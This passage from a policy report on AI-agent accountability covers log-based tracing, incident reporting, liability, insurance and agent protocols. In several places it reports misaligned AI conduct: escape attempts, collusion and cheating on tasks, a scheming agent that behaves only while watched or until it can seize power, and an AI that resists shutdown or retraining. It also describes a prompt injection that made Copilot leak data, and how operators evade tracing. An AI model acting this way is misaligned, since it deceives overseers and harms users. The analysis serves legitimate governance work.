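3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window for the signal. The search happens inside the vendor, so the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.
4. **Act on the match.** The vendor produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can investigate and then warn, slow down or suspend a customer, or pass the results to the authority for further investigation or legal action.

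The simplest signal is a unique code, such as a made-up reference number in a message to customer support. The agent has to send the message to the model to answer it, so the code appears in the vendor's log. But speech recognition can get a code wrong, and a summary can leave it out. The authority can instead use a set of patterns, such as a caller's mood and way of talking, or a web page's purpose and layout. A single pattern is too common to identify anybody, so the authority lists perhaps thirty, secretly picks several, and asks the vendor for sessions that contain most of those.

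### How well the tracing worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first used 200,000 synthetic conversations, like those of a support agent or an automated scam. The second used real web pages like those a scraping agent collects. In the third, an agent built on a small open model tried to solve fifteen purpose-built hacking exercises.

Unique codes worked very well when the operator did nothing to resist. In the conversations and the hacking exercises, the search recovered every code that reached the model. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary processing would remove a code. The eight most durable of the thirty codes each got through more than 60 per cent of the time, even after an AI model had extracted the text.

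The table gives the results with five planted patterns instead of codes. Some resisting operators knew nothing about the patterns, while others knew the full list but not which five the authority had picked. The last column is the share of unmarked material that the vendor's search wrongly matched.

| Setting | No resistance | Resisting, list unknown | Resisting, list known | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
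| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Chocron and colleagues write that the method withstands such resistance, which seems too generous for conversations, where an informed operator escaped detection about four times out of five. Planting more patterns helped, and in a separate test with nine, the vendor still found 84.7 per cent of the conversations. Resistance also made the hacking agent less effective. It solved 46 per cent of its exercises when nobody interfered with its inputs, but only 17 per cent and 9 per cent in two tests in which its operator resisted. An operator who also knew how many patterns counted as a match could escape detection completely, but only by losing between 43 and 84 per cent of the agent's ordinary traffic, depending on the setting.

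The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the patterns easier to find. The false-match rate for hacking was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. Nobody involved searched a vendor's real logs, which would contain a much messier mix of customers.

The method is also limited to agents whose models run at a vendor, including open models that a hosting company runs for its customers, and better detection can't remove that limit. An operator who runs a model entirely on its own machines leaves no vendor logs to search, and Chocron and colleagues put that case outside their scope. They argue that the remaining cases still matter because even capable criminals and spies rely on hosted models. One of their examples is a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets.

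Tracing also fails if the vendor is dishonest or has already deleted its logs. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose zero retention, under which the company stores none of their data unless the law requires it. Tracing would probably fail for those customers.

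### How many innocent accounts would match

A vendor searches so many calls that even a tiny error rate matters. As an invented example, suppose a vendor handles 10 million model calls an hour and the authority asks for a five-minute window, which contains about 833,000 calls. If an unrelated call matches by chance once in a million times, each search will return the correct call and, on average, about 0.8 false matches. Over many searches, nearly half of the matching calls would come from innocent customers. If the authority adds a second, independent signal with the same error rate, the chance that an unrelated call matches both is one in a trillion, and the vendor should expect fewer than one false match per million searches.

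A false-match rate of one in a million is a reasonable assumption only for exact codes. For patterns, Chocron and colleagues report rates from about 0.2 per cent with a strict threshold to 14.2 per cent with a loose one. Applied to 833,000 calls, those rates would give roughly 1,700 to 118,000 false matches. This estimate is rough because they scored whole conversations, pages and sessions rather than single calls, and a vendor has fewer sessions than calls. Even so, a pattern search would often produce a list far too long for people to review.

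A second set of patterns with an error rate of 0.2 per cent would cut 1,700 false matches to about three, but only if the two sets were independent. Patterns in the same conversation are often correlated. For example, an angry caller is also more likely to interrupt. Repeating the trace on another day would help more, though a customer with thousands of simultaneous sessions could match by chance both times. Shortening the time window is probably the easiest improvement. If the authority knows to within five seconds when the agent read the signal, the number of calls in the example falls from 833,000 to about 14,000.

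If a match rests on patterns alone, the vendor therefore has reason to look more closely at the account but only weak grounds for suspending it. Chocron and colleagues likewise want someone to review each match before acting on it, and want authorities and vendors to set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm.

### Incident reports and deployment cards

Tracing can identify the responsible account, but other companies can't learn from the case unless someone reports what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types: how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's errors in handling the task. If a web page tricks an agent into leaking private data, all three may apply. The developer may have failed to screen the agent's inputs, the page contained malicious text, and the agent treated that text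 as a request from its user. Each cause has a different remedy, and an investigator needs the logs to know which ones contributed.

Public incident databases rarely contain logs. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw their cases from news articles, so researchers can use them for broad counts by industry or type of harm but can learn little about causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from the public advisories whether the assistant failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway, so they can't judge how well the fix will hold.

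Publishing full logs would expose users' private information, so Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. The incident report would include the exact model and version, a description of the tools the agent had, and a redacted log. The developer and deployer would keep the full log, including the agent's reasoning and the record of changes to the system, and show it to investigators on request. They would keep logs longer when incidents are more likely or could be more serious, for example when agents can spend money.

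In addition to incident reports, which cover individual failures, Hadfield and colleagues propose a regular report on ordinary use called a *model deployment card*. It would describe what happened after a model's release, whereas a model card mostly describes tests done before it. They suggest publishing one each quarter, with some data public and the rest available only to auditors or regulators. One half would cover outside use, including misuse, successful attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and incidents the company reported to the police. The other half would cover use inside the AI company, including agents' attempts to escape, cheating on tasks, signs of collusion between agents, and the number of employees with access to the model's weights.

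The internal half may be the part of this agenda that most directly serves researchers who worry about takeover. It covers the most capable models where they may first misbehave, and it doesn't depend on shops or banks adopting anything. Hadfield and colleagues expect the cards to be cheap, since companies already have most of the data, and hope that one company's example would put pressure on the others. As with the agents' logs, the weakness is that the company writes the record about itself. If a card reports no escape attempts, there may have been none, or nobody may have noticed them, and the company that looks hardest may report the most.

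### Reconstruction, live control and who reads the logs

A log helps people only after the agent has acted, when they can use it to find the cause of any harm, compensate the victim, change the system and deter careless operators. A live monitor can stop the action, but only if it recognises the problem in time. Nian and colleagues point out that people can inspect an agent's code but not its behaviour before deployment, and that they can't recover evidence afterwards if nobody captured it. While the agent is running, one component can both block an action and write a protected record of it. Their prototype added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds to each action.

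Live checks work best for rules that a computer can test, such as "this tool requires approval". Each request from Maria's sub-agent was within its limits, so checking requests one at a time would have let all thirty through. Somebody who read the log later would have noticed the pattern, but too late for the guesthouse to get its guests back. Logs are much more useful against harms that happen repeatedly and can be repaired than against a harm that happens once and can't be undone.

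Somebody also has to read the logs, which takes time. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a single run may contain from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, sometimes spread over several sub-agents. The deployer's staff will probably read logs after a complaint, the vendor's abuse team after a trace, and auditors or regulators when the law gives them access. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only the final output and that another company may hold the logs she needs. Even a complete log is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the agent or compensate the victim.

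The least clear question is who would read logs across organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests combining several parties' logs to understand these interactions, and keeping the logs for a long time to detect slow or widely spread effects. This would give researchers some evidence on multi-agent risk and perhaps on gradual disempowerment, but it would also create the kind of large store of private information that critics of agent IDs fear. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving each reader only the part they are entitled to see, so that a court reviewing a medical agent's mistake would not get the patient's whole history.

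AI models will probably do most of the log reading because there will be so many logs. The results from Dai and colleagues are also a reason for caution here, since all three of their AI readers overestimated how much independent support they had for their answers, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. Newer models may be more careful, but even a better reader can't check a log without a second record to compare it with. People who worry about scheming will also want a different reader if the first is a copy of the model under investigation.

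## Liability and who pays when an agent causes harm

Even if logs identify the company whose agent caused harm, the company has little reason to behave differently next time unless someone can make it pay. IDs and logs discourage carelessness when an investigator uses them to attribute harm to a legal person, a legal rule makes that person pay, and others take more care because they expect to pay too. Agent infrastructure mostly helps with attribution, and the value of that help depends on the legal rule and on how much money the person identified has.

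### Who could be liable

When an agent causes harm, the obvious parties to hold liable are the user, the deployer and the developer. Each controls something that could prevent an accident, and each may have a way to avoid paying.

| Party | What it controls | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the permissions and the accounts the agent can reach | She may have asked for something harmless, and may have little money |
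| Deployer | The agent's tools, standing instructions, spending limits and monitoring | It can blame the model, and may be a small firm |
| Developer | How the model is trained and tested, and when to release it | It can blame the deployer, who chose how to use the model |

Economists usually want the law to put the cost on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. For Maria's sixty hotel rooms, that was probably the deployer, who could have capped the number of rooms her agents held at once. Companies can also shift losses by contract, as Target did for purchases by shopping agents, but they can't use a contract to shift losses onto a stranger. The Lisbon guesthouse had no contract with the company that supplied Maria's agent, so it has to rely on tort law, which lets people claim for harm outside any contract.

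### What the law provides now

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no country has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk without saying who is responsible when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. That is a fair description of rules written specifically for agents, but ordinary law still applies to the people behind them. Jenkins and colleagues argue instead that European law has plenty of duties but assigns them to roles such as provider, deployer and importer, which don't fit neatly when one firm's model runs inside another firm's software and uses a third firm's tools.

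The usual starting point is negligence, under which a person pays only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful. The EU applies a form of strict liability to defective products, and Jenkins and colleagues note that its revised Product Liability Directive can treat software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

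The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also gives companies a reason to keep good logs, because a court may presume that a product was defective if its maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, lost data and damage to property they don't use solely for work, so the directive doesn't cover the guesthouse's lost bookings. The European Commission also proposed rules to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

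Courts elsewhere have mostly refused to let companies blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, whose AI software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only let the case continue, but it suggests that a supplier, and not just its customer, can sometimes be liable for the result. Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

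In a much larger case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI's link to the agents isn't in doubt, so the case will do more to clarify how much care is enough than how to attribute an agent's actions.

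A company might still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what an unpredictable agent would do. Blycha and colleagues think this defence should fail in Australia, because courts there ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. Published incidents already show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. The argument seems sound, but it relies on negligence cases about things like a road accident and a fly in a bottle of water, and courts have not yet applied them to many agents.

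Blycha and colleagues call the missing link between an agent's technical permissions and a responsible legal person the "legal attribution gap". They propose closing this gap with a registry like those described earlier and adding legal terms that software checks before each action.

### When care pays

Consider a company deciding whether to pay for a precaution. It saves money by taking care only if

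cost of care < chance of being traced × fall in accident probability × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

The formula includes the last term because a court can't collect more than a company has. It assumes strict liability, so a company pays for any accident traced to it.

Suppose care costs a firm $500,000 and cuts the chance of a $20 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the firm could pay the full damages. Care prevents $800,000 of expected harm (4 per cent of $20 million), so it is worthwhile for society. If victims can trace only half of such accidents to the firm, however, care reduces its expected liability by $400,000, which is less than care costs. If they can trace nine in ten, the reduction is $720,000 and care saves the firm money. The firm breaks even when victims can trace 62.5 per cent of accidents.

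This is the best argument that IDs and logs prevent harm as well as helping people deal with it afterwards. A better ID scheme could make a careless company take more care without a new law or any change to the model. In this example, improvements below the threshold have no effect, so raising the chance of tracing harm to the firm from 10 to 50 per cent leaves it as careless as before. Across many firms with different costs, though, each improvement would persuade some of them to take more care.

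The formula also assumes that a traced firm always pays, but victims may not sue, and may lose if they do. If victims sue over 80 per cent of traced accidents and win 80 per cent of those cases, a firm with a 90 per cent chance of being traced has a 57.6 per cent chance of paying. Taking care then saves the firm about $461,000, which is less than the care costs. So even a perfect agent ID is of little use where suing would cost more than the harm, as it would for most of Maria's hotels.

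Under negligence, by contrast, a careful firm would owe nothing even for the accidents that still happen, so taking care would save it everything a careless firm would expect to pay. That is $500,000 if the chance of tracing the harm is one half, and $900,000 if it is nine tenths. Negligence can therefore encourage care more strongly than strict liability, provided courts can tell careful firms from careless ones.

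*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, names the need to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current US law. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer left out, which is hard for the most advanced AI systems because researchers don't yet agree on which precautions are enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do those things are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the damage however careful they were, because the danger remains even when they are careful. Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to ask whether it should run a risky system at all. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* examines the choice between negligence and its alternatives at length.

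### When the harm is larger than the firm

The formula fails when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose the firm in the example has only $10 million. Even if tracing is certain, care saves it 4 per cent of $10 million, or $400,000, and it won't spend $500,000 to save that. Halving its assets has the same effect as halving its chance of being caught. Better IDs or logs can't help, because this already assumes that tracing is certain.

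Above that limit, extra harm costs the firm nothing. Weil's essay for Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would be $10 trillion, which would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. If an accident that killed a thousand people would already bankrupt the company, it has no additional financial reason to prevent one that kills a million.

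The formula also fails if nobody is left to enforce the judgment. If AI systems seized power, or a disaster destroyed the state, no court could use even a perfect record of who was responsible. The company's expected payment for that disaster is zero, whatever its assets. Its executives would still have personal and moral reasons to prevent it, but the law would add none. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters where compensation isn't feasible. If he is right, ordinary liability is weakest for the disasters that most worry safety researchers.

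### Compulsory insurance

One fix is to require a firm to buy insurance before running a risky system. A talk announcement by Harvard College (2026) describes Weil's current version, in which the required coverage grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance increases the money available to compensate victims and gives the insurer a reason to supervise the firm.

Suppose the firm with $10 million must buy cover for the first $10 million of any accident, and tracing is certain. If the insurer can see whether the firm takes care, taking care cuts the fair premium from $500,000 to $100,000. It also saves the firm $400,000 on the part of the loss it would bear itself. Care now saves $800,000 in total and is worth paying for. But if the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge both the same premium, and the saving falls back to $400,000. The victim is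 still better off than without the insurance, but the firm is no more careful.

Agent logs and incident reports are therefore also useful to insurers, who need to know which tools an agent has, how often it fails and whether people really check its actions. Blycha and colleagues argue that firms will be reluctant to use agents at all if lawmakers impose strict liability without infrastructure that lets firms manage and insure the risk.

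Insurers also have limits. They set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from AI catastrophes. Thousands of companies may depend on the same model, so one fault could produce all their claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Insurers manage some risks of this kind, such as hurricanes, by sharing them with other insurers and capping what they will pay, but a cap leaves the worst outcomes uncovered. Compulsory insurance can probably deal with a $20 million accident at a small firm, but not with a catastrophe that kills a million people.

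### Punishing near misses

Weil's other fix addresses those larger risks. He came to the subject from climate policy, as Filan (2024) noted in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and his proposal resembles a pollution charge. Courts award *punitive damages* on top of compensation to punish a defendant and discourage others. If no court could collect after a catastrophe, Weil would have courts use these damages to charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

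Suppose a developer with $20 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $2 million a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $1 million of damage, such as an agent breaking out of a test and disrupting another company. Punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be about $9.8 billion to make the developer bear the remaining $98 million a year of expected harm.

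The scheme is designed so that the developer could pay that sum. But the award would be nearly 10,000 times the actual damage, and US courts would be very unlikely to allow it. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and says his prescriptions are much more controversial than his account of existing law.

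Weil also concedes a more basic limit, which is that his scheme can deter large incidents only if smaller and more likely ones tend to come first. The scheme suits a badly secured agent that sometimes breaks into other companies' computers. But a system that behaves perfectly until it can seize power would cause no smaller incident for a court to punish. So the scheme would work better against dangers that build up visibly than against the scenario that worries researchers who study scheming.

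Companies might also learn to prevent the visible accidents without reducing the danger behind them. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots, the smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He proposes that courts add punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the accident that happened would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This is sensible in principle, but a judge would have to estimate how closely the accident is linked to a disaster that has never happened, using conflicting testimony from experts paid by each side.

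The scheme could also work against the incident reports and model deployment cards discussed earlier. A company facing a multibillion-dollar award over an escaped agent has a strong reason not to record the escape. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident, but that requires someone outside the company who can discover the concealment.

Even people who favour liability disagree about how much AI governance should rely on it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as mostly a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers put other people at risk. Both views have some support. Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harms it can afford to pay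 for, without a regulator having to decide which precautions are best. For harms the firm can't afford, rules that apply before the accident, such as compulsory testing or licensing, have an advantage because they don't depend on collecting money afterwards.

### Agents that follow the law themselves

Liability deters only the people behind an agent, and only if they expect to be caught. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers should also design agents to obey the law, so that an agent would be loyal to its principal but refuse illegal orders. They start with high-stakes uses such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws as written,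 so developers could train them on far more law.

They would also have the law place duties directly on agents. An agent could then have a duty not to commit fraud even if it had no right to own property. The duty would give courts and developers a standard for judging the agent's conduct, even though fining it would be pointless.

In the formula, a law-following agent lowers the probability of an accident even when tracing is poor. This matters most when the principal is a criminal. A fraudster who expects to escape won't pay for precautions, but his agent might still refuse to help him. However, the approach depends on training that works reliably, and researchers who worry about misaligned systems fear that it won't. For example, a scheming agent might follow the law only while someone is checking.

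An agent that obeys the law can also still cause a great deal of harm. Holding sixty hotel rooms and letting them lapse is inconsiderate but probably legal, so a law-following agent might do it. The slow replacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any crime. Agents also work across borders where laws conflict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may break China's labelling rules.

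### Rights as a reason to cooperate

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024) begins with an agent whose goals differ from ours. Humans have reason to switch it off or retrain it. Because the agent knows this, it has reason to resist, and because humans know that, they have reason to act sooner. Each side may do best to attack first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

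Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI could then sell its work and keep what it earned. A large one-off promise not to attack isn't believable, but promises to make many small trades can be, because a side that cheats loses the later trades. Owning property would also give the AI something a court could take, so the formula's asset term would no longer be zero for the agent itself.

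The argument requires the AI to gain more from continued trade than from taking everything, which becomes less plausible as its power grows relative to ours. Even if the peace holds, agents with property rights may come to own a lot, and people's loss of economic influence is central to gradual disempowerment. Hadfield and colleagues propose nearly the opposite policy of heavily limiting agents' access to payment systems so that rogue agents can't accumulate wealth. Savings could give an agent a reason to behave well, since it could lose them, but they could also give it power. Which effect matters more probably depends on how much it has saved.

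### Companies run by AI

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties in one's own name, and companies already have it. Hadfield and colleagues discuss an "A-corp", a company that humans would own but only agents would run. Businesses might trade more readily with agents if they could sue them for breaking a contract. Hadfield and colleagues aren't convinced that personhood is necessary, since existing law can hold the people behind an agent liable. They also warn that owners could use personhood to shift their liability onto the agent.

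Argentina's bill on automated companies is more cautious than President Javier Milei's talk of "non-human corporations" suggests. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the "automated company" in the bill would need a human administrator and would be liable for damage caused by its AI. One of the bill's co-authors compared the idea to supermarkets without cashiers. The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain software and could operate largely without human direction. A separate bill in the Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, has "human responsibility" in its title.

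In August, after weeks of criticism, the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that every automated company would need a person or company responsible for it, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. A month later the bill was still in committee. The academic proposal behind it had included insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability, but critics told Pessarini in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that the bill specified none of these. The government has left the bill off the agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions in December (El Diario Web, *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a Sesiones Extraordinarias*, 2026), so it is very unlikely to pass before 2027.

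A draft law in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, would create an Artificial Intelligence Company that has an AI agent as manager and needs no directors or employees, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026). A human or a company would have to provide enough capital, but would not otherwise be liable for the Artificial Intelligence Company's debts, except in cases such as fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. These companies would operate in a temporary test scheme, would have to tell counterparties that they were dealing with an autonomous entity, and, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, would have to log their activities. Legislators are due to consider the draft in January 2027.

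Critics of Delaware's plan for AI-run companies see it as a way to escape responsibility. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that James Comer, the committee's chair, demanded documents from the state because he feared the plan could protect AI companies and their investors. The law professor Andrew Baker expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware's secretary of state replies that the aim is to settle who is liable.

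The condition for care suggests that the critics have a point. Suppose a parent company with $100 million puts $5 million into an AI company that could cause the $20 million accident. Even if the accident were certain to be traced, care that costs $500,000 would save the parent only $200,000, because the parent can lose no more than its $5 million. A parent can already limit its losses in much the same way with an ordinary subsidiary, but a victim can often sue that subsidiary's human managers for their own carelessness, whereas an AI manager has nothing to lose in a lawsuit. Much of these companies' incentive to be careful would therefore come from the minimum capital that Delaware requires and any insurance it adds.

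## Protocols and access rules between agents

An interaction protocol is a shared technical rule for how agents connect, exchange messages, make agreements or pay. It can limit in advance what an agent is able to do to a stranger, while courts deal with a transaction between two agents only after it has gone wrong.

### What two agents have to settle

Suppose Maria asks her agent to book one room at a Lisbon guesthouse for no more than €180. The guesthouse uses a booking agent from a different company. Maria's agent first has to find that agent and learn what it can do, which engineers call discovery. Each side then needs some evidence of whom it is dealing with, which is authentication. The two agents also need a common message format, so that both read 10/11 as the same date, a clear point at which an enquiry becomes a booking, and a way to pay that leaves a record of Maria's consent.

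Two companies can settle all this privately by writing software to connect their agents, but that soon gets expensive as more companies join. Connecting ten shopping agents to ten sellers takes a hundred such links, whereas with a common protocol each of the twenty companies adapts its agent once. Companies have therefore had good reason to build protocols without prompting from safety researchers.

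### One booking from start to finish

This booking is invented, but each step uses a real protocol.

1. Maria signs a *mandate*, a digital permission for her agent to spend up to €180 on a room in Lisbon. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, defines its form.
2. The agent looks for a free weekend in her calendar through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.
3. The agent opens the guesthouse's website, which refuses the request and asks for a signature. The agent tries again with a request signed with its operator's private key, and gives a web address where the operator publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and lets the agent in.
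4. The agent wants to read a review site that charges two cents a page. The site's server replies that payment is required and states its terms. The agent pays in a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose issuer ties its value to an ordinary currency, and gets the page. The protocol for this is called x402.
5. The agent finds the booking agent's *agent card*, a structured description of what that agent does and how to reach it. It sends Maria's dates through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) and receives an offer of €162.
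6. The agent accepts. The mandate now closes, so that it authorises €162 for this booking and nothing else, and the payment goes through.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, says a closed mandate ties a specific amount to a finalised checkout. Banks now often lack proof of the shopper's instructions, and this record could provide it. Google and PayPal are already combining A2A, which shopping and merchant agents use to communicate, with AP2, which handles payment authorisation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

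Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature in the third step shows only that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether Maria authorised the visit. Somebody who copies the signed request may also be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires, so they recommend a limit of 24 hours. An operator can also drop one address and set up another at any time. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, so they don't try to prevent this. A guesthouse that wants somebody to hold responsible would still need a credential that binds the agent to a person.

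### How widely companies use them

MCP has the best evidence of heavy use. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports that in December 2025 MCP had 10,000 active servers and its developer kits had over 97 million downloads a month. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January.

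The other protocols are younger. A2A's first stable version appeared in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that writes payment specifications. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched a foundation for x402 with 40 members. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) describes x402 as one of at least two standards competing to handle payments between machines. The signed web request is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

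All these figures come from organisations that promote the protocols. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, a company can back A2A without using it, and "98 times" is hard to interpret without January's number. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely designed systems in which separate agents work together. They had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents from different business functions through explicit protocols. So agents' use of tools is already common, but dealings like the one between Maria's agent and the guesthouse's are probably still unusual. That leaves some time to add safety features before many companies depend on the current versions of the protocols.

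### Channels, commitments and rollback

Commercial protocols mostly help transactions go through. Chan and colleagues also propose tools for stopping, securing or reversing transactions, which commercial protocols often lack.

A booking site could create an *agent channel* by giving agents their own interface, or network engineers could create one by giving agents their own block of internet addresses. If a text worm spread from agent to agent, the site could close the channel and keep serving people. Hospitals and payment companies already separate parts of their networks to contain this kind of damage. The site could also use the channel to measure what agents do, refuse those without an ID and apply special rules, such as a right to cancel.

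All of this requires agents to use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest making it more attractive than the websites people use, for example by giving it a simpler interface and allowing more requests per minute. In 2025, agents struggled with websites designed for people, so their operators had a reason to switch, but Chan and colleagues warned that this reason could soon disappear. Meta's Muse already uses an ordinary browser, so the incentive to switch is probably weakening.

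The closest thing in wide use may be a setting offered by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, customers have been able since July 2026 to block agents separately from search engines and from crawlers that collect training data. The setting can only block agents that Cloudflare recognises as agents.

Deposits are a simple *commitment device* that the Lisbon hotels could have used. If each had charged €10 a room, refunded on booking or early cancellation, holding sixty rooms would have tied up €600. Maria's sub-agent had no permission to pay, so it would have needed further authority from her to hold even one room. Another device is the assurance contract, which Kickstarter uses, in which people pay only if enough others also pledge. It helps when everyone would benefit from a project but nobody wants to pay for it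 alone.

Chan and colleagues extend this idea to AI development. Agents that run AI companies in the future might promise not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their rivals promise the same. They could write the promise as a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. Each company might deposit a large sum and lose it if it broke the promise. Cheating would be hard to detect, however, because a smart contract can check payments on its own blockchain but needs a reliable digital source for anything that happens elsewhere, and a company that secretly trained a model would not provide one.

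Chan and colleagues warn that binding promises could disadvantage people who are less able to use such technology. If sellers' agents could make reliable promises to one another, they might also keep prices high more easily.

*Rollback* already exists for some payments, since US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs a communication channel could withdraw a worm's messages before more agents read them. Two strangers who might not otherwise risk letting their agents trade could also do so if an independent monitor can reverse the deal when one agent turns out to have hijacked the other.

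Merchants have reason to resist rollback, because it is hard to plan stock around orders that may be reversed. Easy reversal could also make users and developers careless, since others would bear part of the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, so that users who want access to rollback pay a premium or a share of each loss. Some actions, such as disclosing a medical record to a stranger, can't be undone. Rollback is therefore most useful when the harm is financial and somebody notices it quickly.

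### Limits on what agents can pay

A mandate limits how much of Maria's money her agent can spend, but not how much an agent with a criminal principal, or no principal, can collect from other people. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the new payment protocols standardise transactions but do nothing to stop an agent from accumulating financial power. They propose compliance checks before an agent can transact, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

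They also see a risk that agents will move to less regulated systems if these rules are too strict. Cryptocurrency is the obvious alternative and the hardest to control, because anybody can create a wallet without showing identification, nobody can reverse a payment, and there is little oversight. An agent shut out of banks could do informal work, take payment in cryptocurrency and keep its savings in hidden wallets.

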